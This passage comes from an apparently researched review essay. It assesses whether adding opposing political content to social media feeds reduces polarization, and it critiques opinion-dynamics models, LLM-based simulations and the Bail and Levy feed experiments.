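The same problem must affect Φ, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate because Vendeville and colleagues don't give the model's average Φ without insertion. A single feed with an echo of 0.55 has a Φ of at least 0.62, however the other parties divide the rest. The average over many unequal feeds can be lower than that. For an echo of 0.73, the single-feed minimum is 0.49, but the measured average was 0.38. The model's average Φ probably still started well above 0.38, so a good part of the reported doubling is not an effect of the policy.

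The model does better at predicting which users have more one-sided feeds. In slides from April 2023, Vendeville and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between modelled and measured echo, with a typical error of 0.20. Correlations for individual parties' shares were higher, between 0.91 and 0.97. A correlation can be high even when every prediction is too low, so these figures don't show that the headline result is accurate.

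The slides also report a simulation in which users prefer to repost content from their own side. The average error on echo drops from 0.20 to 0.068, which is strong evidence that random reposting was the model's main flaw. However, this simulation used the feeds as they were, and the slides don't report a new search for the best curated posts under the more realistic assumption.

Later work on the same election supports this diagnosis. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, tried to predict each user's party from the network alone. In the voter model, simulated users repeatedly copy the opinion of someone they retweet, while the accounts of parties and activist groups never change theirs. Each simulated user's most frequent opinion matched the real user's party in 92.5% of cases. Predictions based on who follows whom were less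 accurate. If people retweeted at random from the posts of accounts they follow, their retweets would be unlikely to predict their party so much better than their follows do.

The two-party example gives a rough idea of what a 2% budget would achieve with realistic reposting. The full French dataset contains about 7.8 million retweets and 2.4 million original tweets, so we assume that each user reposts three times for every post they write. With random reposting, a 2% budget then lowers the own-side share from 0.75 to 0.71, close to the 5-point drop in the French model. With a threefold preference for the own side, it lowers the share from 0.87 to 0.85, which is still slightly more than the direct effect but too little to open up an echo chamber.

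If reposting contributes nothing, reducing the average echo in the French data from 0.73 to 0.50 requires a budget of about 32%. The true figure is presumably somewhat lower, since 11% of retweets crossed party lines, but it is very unlikely to be near 2%.

### Two per cent of what?

These budgets are shares of the partisan posts only, and most of a typical feed isn't political, so the second premise is more plausible than it appears from the corrected model.

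One example is an American Facebook user who sees 267 posts a day, about 18 of them political. If those 18 split the same way as posts from partisan sources, about 14 come from the user's own side and 4 from the other. Adding ten posts from the other side would balance them. Those ten would be more than a third of the user's political posts but less than 4% of the feed. The platform would not need anyone to repost them.

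For a user who sees little politics, curated content can balance the political part of the feed while making up only a small share of the whole. But adding it would also increase the amount of politics in that feed by more than half, which many users may not welcome. For someone who reads mostly political posts, like many of the accounts in the French study, balance would require replacing a large part of the feed.

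The sum also assumes that users see the inserted posts, as does the model by Vendeville and colleagues, in which a curated post is as visible as any other. On a real platform, the ranking algorithm could push curated posts down the feed, as Facebook's did with posts from the opposing outlets in Levy's experiment.

### Exposure, opinions and preferences

The quadratic program maximizes the diversity of what people see. It contains no measure of extremity or hostility, and opinions in the model are fixed, so a Le Pen supporter writes only pro-Le Pen posts both before and after the intervention.

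Vendeville and colleagues describe their method as accounting for users' preferences, but it does so only in that a small budget leaves most of the feed unchanged. The program does not distinguish a curated post that the user might like from one that the user would hate. In their conclusion, they suggest adding a penalty for changing a feed too much, partly to prevent backfire. Vendeville's doctoral thesis, *The echo chamber effect in social networks* (2023), presents algorithms that take individual preferences into account for the same reason. Such a penalty would presumably lower the gain in Φ for a given budget.

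Newer models separate seeing a post from reposting it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) fits one to the Italian political debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines whose posts a user sees, and another which of those posts the user retweets. In 54 of 55 months, it described users' retweets better than a baseline that assumed little change from month to month. In simulations, showing users relatively more from accounts unlike themselves made the network less segregated, so a diversity policy can have some effect even when users are choosy about what they retweet. The simulations changed how the platform weights accounts and did not insert extra posts, so they don't provide a corrected figure for B.

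In another recent model, the effect of adding posts depends on how the platform chooses them. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (Wang and Chang, 2026) simulates users who see some posts through the accounts they follow and the rest through an algorithm that estimates their tastes from past retweets. It measures the topical diversity of users' retweets on a scale from 0 to 1. Average diversity was 0.57 with no algorithm, peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12% of posts, was back at 0.57 at about 35%, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm supplied all posts.

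Wang and Chang suggest that a little personalization introduces topics that are rare among a user's contacts, while a lot of it keeps showing topics the user already likes. But in the French model, inserting more content always helps, because the platform picks whatever the feeds lack. An ordinary recommendation system that fills a third of the feed with suggested posts may not be adding any diversity.

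The peak at 12% isn't a recommended amount of curated content for political balance. Wang and Chang counted topics such as health and defence, and a user could cover all of them by retweeting only Democrats. They also ran these simulations on randomly generated follower networks, in which like-minded people don't cluster together as they do on Twitter.

### Choosing which users to target

To treat users fairly, Vendeville and colleagues give each one the same budget. A platform that wanted to intervene as little as possible might instead concentrate on a few users. In *Tell me something my friends do not know*, Matakos and Gionis (2018) asked which k users a platform should choose.

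They give each user i a number sᵢ for the political leaning of the content that user sees. In the main version of the problem it is either −1 or 1, say liberal or conservative. The diversity index of the whole network is

η = Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of connected users and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection. A pair who see the same kind of content add nothing. A pair who see opposite kinds add 4 times the strength of their connection. The platform may change the content of k users from one side to the other, or spend a budget of k if some users are harder to change than others, and it wants η to be as high as possible.

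The best choices are usually well-connected people surrounded by their own side. Suppose a woman who sees liberal content has five friends who also see liberal content and don't know one another. Switching the woman to conservative content creates five mixed friendships, while switching one of the friends creates only one. Switching both creates four, because the two now see the same content. A platform that picks people for their individual effects can therefore waste some of its choices.

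This interaction makes finding the best set of users NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Matakos and Gionis also offer a proof that no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible gain (unless P = NP). But the proof uses a network in which some connections have negative strength, which their definition of the problem excludes, so it doesn't rule out such a method for networks of ordinary friendships.

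Simple methods did well. The better of the two "greedy" algorithms repeatedly adds the user who helps most given those already picked, then tries replacing some of its choices. On a network of 105 books about American politics, linked if people often bought them together, it matched the exact optimum when it was allowed to change a fifth of the books. The exact method ran in reasonable time only on networks of about a hundred members, while the greedy one could handle thousands.

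The most impressive result comes from a network of 18,893 Twitter users who followed Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in late 2016. Changing 1% of them raised the index from 28,164 to 117,950. The published scores appear to count each mixed connection as 1 rather than 4, since some aren't divisible by 4. If so, the share of mixed connections rose from about 10% to 44%. The gain came from a small number of hubs, since the roughly 190 chosen users each added about 475 mixed connections on average, while the average user in the network had only about 29 connections in total.

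"Changing" a user here means replacing an entirely liberal feed with an entirely conservative one, or the reverse, which is much more than inserting a few posts. The index rises because the user now sees different content than their friends do, but the user's own feed is as one-sided as before.

The friends' feeds don't change in this calculation either, because Matakos and Gionis don't model posts travelling from one user to another. A friend would benefit only if the chosen user passed on some of the new content, and the French retweets suggest that a committed partisan often wouldn't. The formulation could partly allow for this by setting a higher cost for users who are unlikely to cooperate, but in the experiments every user had the same cost.

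## When exposure moderates opinions and when it hardens them in theory

The model of French Twitter keeps every user's opinion fixed, however diverse the feeds become. Concluding that diverse feeds moderate people also requires an influence rule, which specifies how a person's opinion changes after reading a post. Researchers have proposed several rules, with different predictions about whether opposing posts moderate or harden opinions. Nearly all of this work concerns policy opinions rather than warmth toward the other party, so it bears on only half of the third premise.

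### A rule with a threshold

Opinions can be modeled as positions on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). In this model, a post less than a threshold distance *T* from the reader's opinion moves that opinion toward the post by a fraction *a* of the distance between them. A post farther away moves the opinion away by the same fraction. Researchers call these responses assimilation and repulsion.

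For example, with a = 0.1 and T = 1, a conservative at 0.6 moves to 0.54 after reading a centrist post at 0, which is 0.6 away. A left-wing post at −0.6 is 1.2 away, so it moves the same reader to 0.72. A platform that inserts one post a day could moderate or harden this reader, depending on which post it picks. One post at −0.6 also undoes the effect of about two posts at 0, because repulsion only occurs at long distances and the shift grows with distance. Φ ignores distance, so a post at 0 and a post at −0.6 raise it equally if both come from the opposing party.

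*Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) simulates 100 people who follow such a rule. Opinions range from 0 to 1, and each interaction moves a person by a quarter of the distance between the two opinions. When two people meet, they interact with probability (1/2)^(d/E), where d is the distance between their opinions and E is their exposure to other views. With E = 0.1, people 0.1 apart interact half the time and people 0.2 apart interact a quarter of the time. Raising E is roughly equivalent to diversifying everyone's feed.

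The outcome depended mainly on T. The population usually split between the two extremes when T was 0.25 or less, and converged on a single position when T was 0.55 or more. In between, more exposure made polarization worse. At T = 0.3, a moderate majority lasted a long time if E was 0.1 or less, but people soon moved to the extremes if E was 0.15 or more.

When Axelrod and colleagues gave each person in the model a 1% chance of moving back toward their original opinion instead of interacting with someone, polarization roughly halved. With a chance of 4% or more, it stayed near its low starting level. So if people have stable reasons for their views, such as their income, repulsion may polarize them much less than it does in the basic model.

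### Backfire among people with strong views

In the BEBA model (short for "backfire effect and biased assimilation"), backfire depends on how strongly the reader and the source hold opposite views. Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation*, give each source a weight

w = βyp + 1

where y is the reader's opinion, p is the source's opinion and β is the reader's "entrenchment". The reader's new opinion is a weighted average of the two:

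new y = (w₀y + wp) / (w₀ + w)

Here w₀ is the weight the reader gives their own current opinion. When the reader and the source agree, yp is positive and the reader gives the source extra weight, which is biased assimilation. Mild disagreement lowers the source's weight. If βyp falls below −1, that weight becomes negative and the reader moves away from the source.

Suppose β = 4, w₀ = 10 and the reader is at 0.6. A source at −0.3 gets a weight of 0.28 and moves the reader to 0.58. A source at −0.6 gets a weight of −0.44 and moves the reader to 0.66. Repeated exposure eventually brings the reader to −0.3 with the milder source, but to 1 with the stronger one. Readers move toward either source if they start below a tipping point of −1/(βp), where p is the source's position, and away from it if they start above. The tipping point is 0.83 for the milder source and 0.42 for the stronger one.

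BEBA and the threshold rule predict backfire in different readers. Under BEBA with β = 4, a reader with an opinion of 0.1 never backfires, because the weight can't fall below 0.6. Under the threshold rule with T = 1, a post at −1 would repel the same reader. If BEBA is right, a platform can show moderates posts of any opinion and only has to be careful with strong partisans.

Chen and colleagues also proved that in a network where everyone has the same β and w₀ = 1, everyone ends at one extreme or the other if β is greater than 1/m², where m is the strength of the weakest initial opinion. Everyone ends in agreement if β is less than 1/M², where M is the strength of the strongest. If initial opinions range in strength from 0.5 to 0.8, a β above 4 guarantees extremes and one below 1.56 guarantees agreement.

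In both of these ranges, the outcome doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, as long as the network is in one piece. Rearranging feeds could change whether opinions reach consensus or extremes only if β is between the two limits. Chen and colleagues calculated that polarization begins at β values from 2.9 to 11.7 on six Twitter networks. But they did not estimate how entrenched the actual users were, so their results don't show whether those users were above or below the threshold.

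### A recommender that follows its user

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, assume that posts only ever attract. Opinions x run from 0 to 1, and a post with position r changes the reader's opinion to

new x = (1−α)x + αr

This rule is the same as the threshold rule, but has no threshold. A reader's new opinion always lies between their old opinion and the post's position, so no post can move a reader further from it.

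Polarization in this model comes from the recommender, which shows posts at position 1 to every user above 0.5 and posts at position 0 to everyone else. A user who starts at 0.55 gradually drifts to 1. To counter this, the platform replaces a share ε of its recommendations with posts from random positions between 0 and 1.

How much this helps depends on the average post a user sees, because the user's opinion settles near it. For a user above 0.5, that average is (1−ε) × 1 + ε × 0.5, or 1 − ε/2. De Pasquale and colleagues use ε = 0.2 to show that diversity reduces polarization compared with no diversity. But their two groups, which start at averages of 0.6 and 0.4, would still move apart, to near 0.9 and 0.1. To keep them where they started, the platform would have to make about 80% of its recommendations at random.

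De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement is proportional to x times r. They simulated 100 users for 30 steps, with 200 trials, and plotted engagement against polarization for different values of ε. Higher values of ε reduced both polarization and engagement. The table shows the long-run values implied by their equations for two groups of equal size, if each post changes opinions only slightly.

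| ε | Average opinions of the two groups | Gap | Engagement (100 when ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 52 |

The trade-off follows from the assumptions, so the curve isn't evidence that real platforms face it. The engagement formula also oddly counts no engagement when a user at 0 sees a post at 0, even though the user agrees with it completely. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, in which case diversity might reduce engagement less than the curve suggests, or not at all. They also expect a platform to do better than random selection by choosing posts that offer a new viewpoint but suit the user's other tastes.

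### Recommending from a wider social circle

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, also assume that influence only attracts, but add friends and stubbornness. For a single topic, a user's new opinion is

new u = λu₀ + (1−λ) × (weighted average of current opinions)

where u₀ is the user's original opinion and λ is their stubbornness. The average covers the user, the people who influence them and the creator whose content the platform recommends. Creators follow a similar rule and drift toward the opinions of their audience.

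The recommender averages the opinions of everyone within d steps of the user in the network. It then offers the five creators whose opinions are closest to that average, and the user picks one. With d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion. With d = 1, it adds the people who influence the user directly, with d = 2 the people who influence them, and so on.

In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 produced tight clusters of users around creators. With d = 6 the clusters weakened, but users got content far from their own opinions, which is defined as low satisfaction in the model. The best compromise was d = 3, which greatly reduced clustering but kept satisfaction high. Schüepp and colleagues also tried the method on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, although they had to invent the users' opinions.

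A platform couldn't simply copy d = 3 from the simulation. The average simulated user had 11 direct influencers, so three steps could reach up to 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 people if their circles didn't overlap, more than twice the simulated population. Even with a lot of overlap, the recommender may have been averaging over much of the network. On French Twitter, where people mostly followed their own party, a small d would mostly return the views of the user's own side.

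Less clustering also doesn't necessarily mean less extreme opinions. The measure reflects whether people form separate groups, so a population spread evenly from −1 to 1 scores low even though many people hold opinions near the ends.

If repulsion occurs, this design may still be safer than inserting posts from the opposing camp. For a user at 0.6 whose wider circle averages 0.2, the recommended creators would be about 0.4 away, well within a threshold of 1. Schüepp and colleagues did not test this because their model has no repulsion.

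### Random opinions as a nudge

Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, use a rule in which a contact pushes people toward the contact's side of the issue, whatever their own position. The speed at which person i's opinion changes is

−xᵢ + K Σ tanh(αxⱼ) + DR

The first term pulls the person back toward neutral. The second term adds up the pushes from each person j they currently interact with, and tanh limits each push to between −1 and 1. K is the strength of social influence and α is how controversial the issue is. The last term is the nudge R, with strength D.

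Under this rule, two mild conservatives make each other more conservative, much as the groups did in Sunstein's Colorado experiment. The simulated people mostly interact with others who hold similar opinions, so they split into two opposing camps.

Currin and colleagues first tried making people more likely to interact with those holding opposite opinions, the remedy that most resembles cross-cutting posts. It failed at every probability they tried. In many runs, the two sides moved further apart or the whole population ended up on one side. When contacts are random, the most active people can pull everyone else to their side.

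They then added the random dynamical nudge:

R = √n × (average opinion of n random people − average opinion of everyone)

Each person got a fresh sample at every step, usually of 30 people. With D = 3, the two camps merged into one group centred on neutral. Giving everyone the same sample didn't work. With D = 5, more people held extreme opinions than with D = 3, and those who were already most extreme became more so. The population could quickly polarize again after the nudge stopped.

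The nudge is mathematically closer to noise than to showing people a random selection of their peers' opinions, which is how Currin and colleagues describe it. Suppose a person at 0.8 gets a sample that averages 0.2, in a population that averages 0. The sample is more moderate than the person, but its average is above the population's, so R is positive and the nudge pushes the person further right. These pushes cancel out on average. Random noise unrelated to anyone's opinion also broke up the camps.

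A simpler version, in which each person sees one random opinion, also worked and is easier to imagine on a platform. But it worked only when that opinion had at least as much weight as an ordinary interaction, which seems like much more than one post in fifty could have.

### The same platforms under two rules

Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model of Opinion Dynamics*, shows most directly how much the effect of exposure depends on the influence rule. The paper runs the same three platform designs under two different rules. One design favours posts similar to the user's opinion, one ignores opinions, and one favours posts at a distance from the user's opinion that provokes controversy.

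Under the first rule, people move toward opinions less than 0.3 away from their own and ignore the rest. The opinion-blind platform then reduces fragmentation, while the similarity-based one preserves echo chambers. Under the second rule, people also move away from opinions at least 0.9 away, and the opinion-blind platform becomes the most polarizing and the similarity-based one the least. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average distance from the centre ended at 1.00 on the opinion-blind platform, the highest possible value, compared with 0.95 on the controversy-seeking one and 0.79 on the similarity-based one.

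For two equal camps at y and −y that already repel each other, Araújo derives the speed at which each moves outward:

speed = 2cpy

Here p is the share of posts from the other camp, and c combines people's responsiveness, the share of attention they give the platform and the strength of repulsion. Doubling p doubles the speed at which opinions harden. When the camps are at 0.5 and −0.5, p is 50% on the opinion-blind platform and about 2% on the similarity-based one, so opinions harden much more slowly in the echo chamber. Araújo treats repulsion as a contested assumption and explores its consequences.

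The favourable result from De Pasquale and colleagues is just as sensitive. Suppose we add a threshold of 0.5 to their rule and show random posts to a user at 0.9. About 60% of the posts attract the user, from an average distance of 0.2, while the other 40% repel the user, from an average distance of 0.7. The net effect pushes the user outward, so random posts would increase polarization among people with strong views.

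### Simulated users who read the posts

None of these equations accounts for the content of posts. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the equations with language models. Each of 100 simulated users had an opinion about remote work and a level of stubbornness. A language model wrote their posts and determined how each recipient's opinion changed.

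The researchers compared a network without recommendations to four recommendation systems. Two added permanent connections between users, and two showed individual posts to extra people. One system of each kind matched users who shared many contacts, and the other also factored in how similar their opinions were. After 200 steps, polarization (the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1 on their scale) was 0.64 without recommendations. All four systems raised it by 0.05 to 0.12.

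Part of the increase came from volume, because users with recommendations saw more posts in the same number of steps. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of exposures, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. None of the systems deliberately inserted opposing views, so the experiment doesn't test a diversity policy. But it suggests that a platform that adds posts to a feed, instead of replacing existing ones, should check whether the extra volume alone has an effect.

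Reading a post from the other side appeared to backfire in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model, with simulated users moving further toward their own side. But users also became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases after reading a more moderate post from their own side, so much of the apparent backfire may be a general tendency of these models to drift toward extremes. Tone also mattered, as adding one dismissive sentence to a post cut the share of opponents who moved toward its author from 53% to 27%.

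These percentages may not reflect how people respond. *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), which simulates opinions about vaccines, found that the share of repulsive responses fell to 29.6% when the prompts gave the agents more diverse styles of communication. If rewording a prompt can change how often backfire occurs, the simulation can't establish how often it occurs in humans.

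### Telling the rules apart

The table shows what three rules predict for the reader at 0.6, with a = 0.1 and T = 1. Modellers call the second rule bounded confidence. Researchers can test the rules by measuring someone's opinion, showing them one post at a known distance from that opinion, and measuring again.

| Influence rule | After a post at 0 | After a post at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction at any distance | 0.54 | 0.48 |
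| Attraction within T, no response beyond it | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Attraction within T, repulsion beyond it | 0.54 | 0.72 |

All three make the same prediction for the centrist post, so an experiment that uses only mild disagreement can't distinguish between them.

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 89 students rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100, saw another person's answers and rated the statements again. The larger the disagreement, the further they moved toward the other person. The fitted equation predicts a shift of about 2 points when the two answers are 20 points apart and about 17 points when they are 80 points apart.

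Some of that slope may come from noise in people's answers. Someone who answers 95 the first time will tend to answer a little lower the second time. Because most other people's answers are also below 95, this drop can look like a move toward the opinion the person was shown. Asking a comparison group twice without showing them an opinion would show how large this effect is.

In the second experiment, Takács and colleagues tried to make 100 students dislike their partners, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game. After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of these exchanges, compared with 7.4% in the control condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the manipulation was weak, as average liking fell only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale. The researchers also deliberately left out group labels, whereas a Republican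 who reads a post by a Democratic politician knows which side it comes from.

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on social media*, came closer to the conditions of a feed. They recruited people on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after they read arguments from different ideological positions. People generally moved toward the arguments, and how far they moved depended on how similar they thought the source was to them. The study found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when disagreements were very large. In a simulation based on these estimates, showing people more opposing opinions reduced polarization.

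This supports the third premise better than any of the models with invented parameters, because the influence rule comes from data. But those data come from arguments read in a single experiment, so applying the rule to months of posts from political opponents is a large extrapolation.

Data from real networks are harder to interpret, because researchers seldom know which posts a person paid attention to. Suppose someone at 0 follows two accounts, one at 0.4 and one at −0.8, reads only the first and moves to 0.04. The average of the two accounts is −0.2, so a researcher who uses the average will mistake this attraction for repulsion. Outside events can also make a feed appear to backfire, for example when a scandal pushes everyone to the right while a left-wing feed pulls slightly to the left.

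Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, using a model in which a person attends to one source at a time and often doesn't respond to it. Modelling attention this way improved predictions on 14 of 15 datasets, and usually helped far more than choosing a different influence rule. On more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether influence is proportional to the distance between opinions. The apparent thresholds or repulsion in earlier studies of such data may therefore be artefacts of how researchers treated attention.

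A rise in polarization isn't proof of repulsion. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which an exchange of arguments could explain polarization without anyone moving away from an opponent's views. Hearing mostly arguments for one's own side is also a standard explanation of the group polarization that worried Sunstein.

To identify which rule applies to political feeds, an experiment would have to randomly vary how far the inserted posts are from each user's opinion, record which ones the user read, and follow a comparison group who saw none. Just comparing users who were shown opposing posts with users who weren't isn't enough. If the threshold rule is right and a user at 0.6 gets two posts at 0 for every one at −0.6, the effects roughly cancel, and the experiment will show no change even though each post shifted the user's opinion.

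## Experiments that add opposing views to people's feeds

In most experiments on real feeds, researchers add posts from the other political side to some people's feeds, leave other feeds alone, and later compare the two groups' survey answers. The two best-known experiments seem to contradict each other. A month of opposing messages on Twitter made Republicans more conservative, while two months of opposing news on Facebook made people slightly less hostile to the other party and didn't change their policy views.

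### A month of opposing tweets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one, but nobody knew this when they accepted. The bots picked messages at random from 4,176 political accounts, including those of politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups. For someone who otherwise saw 200 tweets a day, the bot would supply about 11% of the feed, far more than the 2% budget in the French model.

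About 65% of the invited Democrats and 57% of the invited Republicans followed the bot. To encourage them to read its tweets, the researchers paid up to another $18 for weekly quizzes on the content. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before each quiz. Half of the followers could identify the animal.

Participants rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month. Invited Republicans moved an average of 0.12 points, or 0.11 standard deviations, in a conservative direction compared with Republicans who weren't invited. This is equivalent to each of them moving one point on slightly more than one of the ten statements. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.21 points. Invited Democrats moved 0.02 points in a liberal direction, which could easily be due to chance.

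Bail and colleagues also estimated the effect on Republicans who complied with the experiment to different degrees.

| Republicans assumed to be affected | Number | Estimated shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 316 | 0.12 |
| Those who followed the bot all month | 181 | 0.19 |
| Those who answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | 0.31 |
| Those who answered all of them correctly | 53 | 0.60 |

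The estimated hardening of views is larger among people who paid more attention, mostly because of how it is calculated. The method assumes that the bot affected only the people in a given row, so it divides the average shift by their share of everyone invited. The 53 best quiz-takers were 17% of the invited Republicans, and dividing the average shift of 0.12 by 0.17 gives about 0.7, close to the reported 0.60. That estimate is right only if the bot had no effect on people who got some of the questions right, but they had evidently read some of the tweets. The Democratic estimates grow in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14, without becoming more statistically significant. The most sensible estimate for a Republican who followed the bot is 0.19.

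The evidence that the two parties responded differently is also weaker than the evidence that Republicans' views shifted. Republicans moved 0.10 points further toward their own side than Democrats did toward theirs, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error for that difference is also about 0.10 points.

It is also uncertain whether opposing views caused the shift. No one in the experiment followed a bot from their own side, so the study can't separate the effect of opposing messages from the effect of seeing more politics of any kind. Bail and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Republicans may have been reacting to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted.

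### Subscriptions to opposing news outlets

Levy ran a larger experiment on Facebook, starting in February and March 2018 with 37,494 people recruited through Facebook advertisements. Levy did not pay them to subscribe to the outlets on offer, which included MSNBC and the New York Times on the liberal side and Fox News and the Wall Street Journal on the conservative side. Of the people offered outlets from the opposing side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered like-minded outlets.

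The offer changed feeds only a little. Among participants whose browsers recorded what they saw, those offered opposing outlets saw an average of 31 extra posts from them over two weeks, equal to about 1.3% of the 2,335 posts seen by people with no offer. This share is close to the 2% budget that Vendeville and colleagues proposed, so the experiment is a useful test of what such a small change can do.

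The intervention had a surprisingly large effect on what people read. On average, they visited the opposing outlets' own websites about 3 times in two weeks instead of 1.7, a 79% increase. They didn't compensate by reading more from their own side elsewhere. They also shared the opposing outlets' posts about twice as often as before, and the increase remained when Levy counted only posts shared without a comment. The effect on the slant of people's news weakened over time but was still detectable after twelve weeks.

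About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants took a final survey. Levy combined five measures of affective polarization, including the feeling thermometer and a question about a child marrying someone from the other party. On this combined measure, people offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than people offered like-minded ones. For those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees for everyone offered opposing outlets and 0.96 degrees for subscribers, but these thermometer results were significant only at the 10% level.

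Policy views hardly changed. Levy asked twenty questions about issues and politicians in the news, such as tariffs and the investigation into Russian election interference. On average, the answers of people offered conservative outlets and people offered liberal ones differed by 0.005 standard deviations. Given the margin of error, the effect could be no larger than 0.8% of the ordinary gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy also checked whether the average concealed a backfire effect, with liberals and conservatives moving in opposite directions, and found none.

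The result on feelings compares opposing outlets with like-minded outlets, so part of the difference could come from like-minded news making people more hostile. Levy's comparisons with people who received no offer suggest that the opposing outlets accounted for most of the difference. But 49% of the people who received no offer completed the final survey, against 46% of the others, and when Levy made the most cautious assumptions about those who didn't complete it, an effect of zero was still possible.

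The news made participants like their opponents better without changing their minds. Levy found little sign that they had learned new facts or come to see the other party as less extreme. The largest change was that they found it easier to see things from the other party's point of view. To explain this, Levy suggests that participants learned some of their opponents' reasons but didn't find them very important. For example, a conservative who reads the New York Times on gun control may come to understand why someone wants stricter background checks, and still oppose them.

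The 0.96-degree improvement is small, but the intervention was also small. The thermometer gap among Americans grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are counted. Among people who accepted the nudge, the improvement therefore equals about a tenth to a quarter of that growth. Levy also compares the improvement with an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which leaving Facebook for a month narrowed the gap by 2.09 degrees, though that result was not statistically significant.

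Levy estimates that a feed with equal shares of like-minded and opposing news would narrow the gap by 3.94 degrees. Such a feed is probably unrealistic, because it would triple the opposing share of partisan news to a level few people choose anywhere. If people saw the same mix in their Facebook feeds as on the news sites they reach in other ways, the gap would narrow by an estimated 0.24 to 0.62 degrees only. Both estimates assume people would keep using Facebook as before.

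### How both results can be right

Bail and colleagues reported only policy views, so their results don't conflict with Levy's on feelings toward the other party. A Republican could move to the right on taxes after a month of liberal tweets and also come to dislike Democrats less. The results do conflict on policy, since Bail's Republicans became more conservative and Levy's conservatives did not.

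One possible reason is the type of source. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, while Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. Levy thinks opinion leaders from the other side are more likely to upset people. Bail and colleagues raise a similar possibility, since political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters. In the threshold models of the previous section, sources with views far from a person's own push that person further away. But Bail and colleagues' bots also retweeted media organizations, so the two experiments differed only partly in the sources they used. Neither experiment randomly varied the type of source, so neither can show that it mattered.

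Whether participants could choose what they saw may matter more. Bail's participants agreed to follow an account without knowing its politics, and then had a financial incentive to keep reading it. According to Levy, they were also asked to turn off Twitter's ranking so that they would see the tweets. Levy's participants knew which outlets they were being offered and could refuse them, skip their posts or unsubscribe. Only about 35% of conservatives offered liberal outlets subscribed to any, compared with 54% of liberals offered conservative ones. Conservatives who would have been infuriated by MSNBC presumably didn't subscribe to it.

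A platform's own policy could resemble either experiment. If the platform suggests accounts to follow, as Levy did, the users most likely to react badly can decline. If it inserts posts directly, users haven't chosen them, as in the Twitter experiment, but unlike that experiment's participants, they aren't paid to read the posts, so an angry Republican could scroll past.

The experiments also differed in how many posts they added. The Twitter bot posted about 14 messages a day when averaged over all invited Republicans, including those who refused, while Levy's participants saw two or three extra posts a day. If backfire is proportional to the number of posts, the effect of 0.11 standard deviations on Twitter would shrink to about 0.02 on Facebook, which would be hard to detect among conservatives alone. Levy's result is therefore good evidence that adding a few posts a day does little harm,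 but weaker evidence about adding many more.

Araújo's repulsion model could explain the Twitter result, but it treats both sides alike, so it can't explain why only Republicans moved. Chance is another possible explanation, which can be checked by seeing whether backfire appears in other experiments.

### Later searches for backfire

The idea of backfire predates social media. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students read mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterwards, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they held their original views more strongly. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) used three large survey experiments to test whether such reactions are common.

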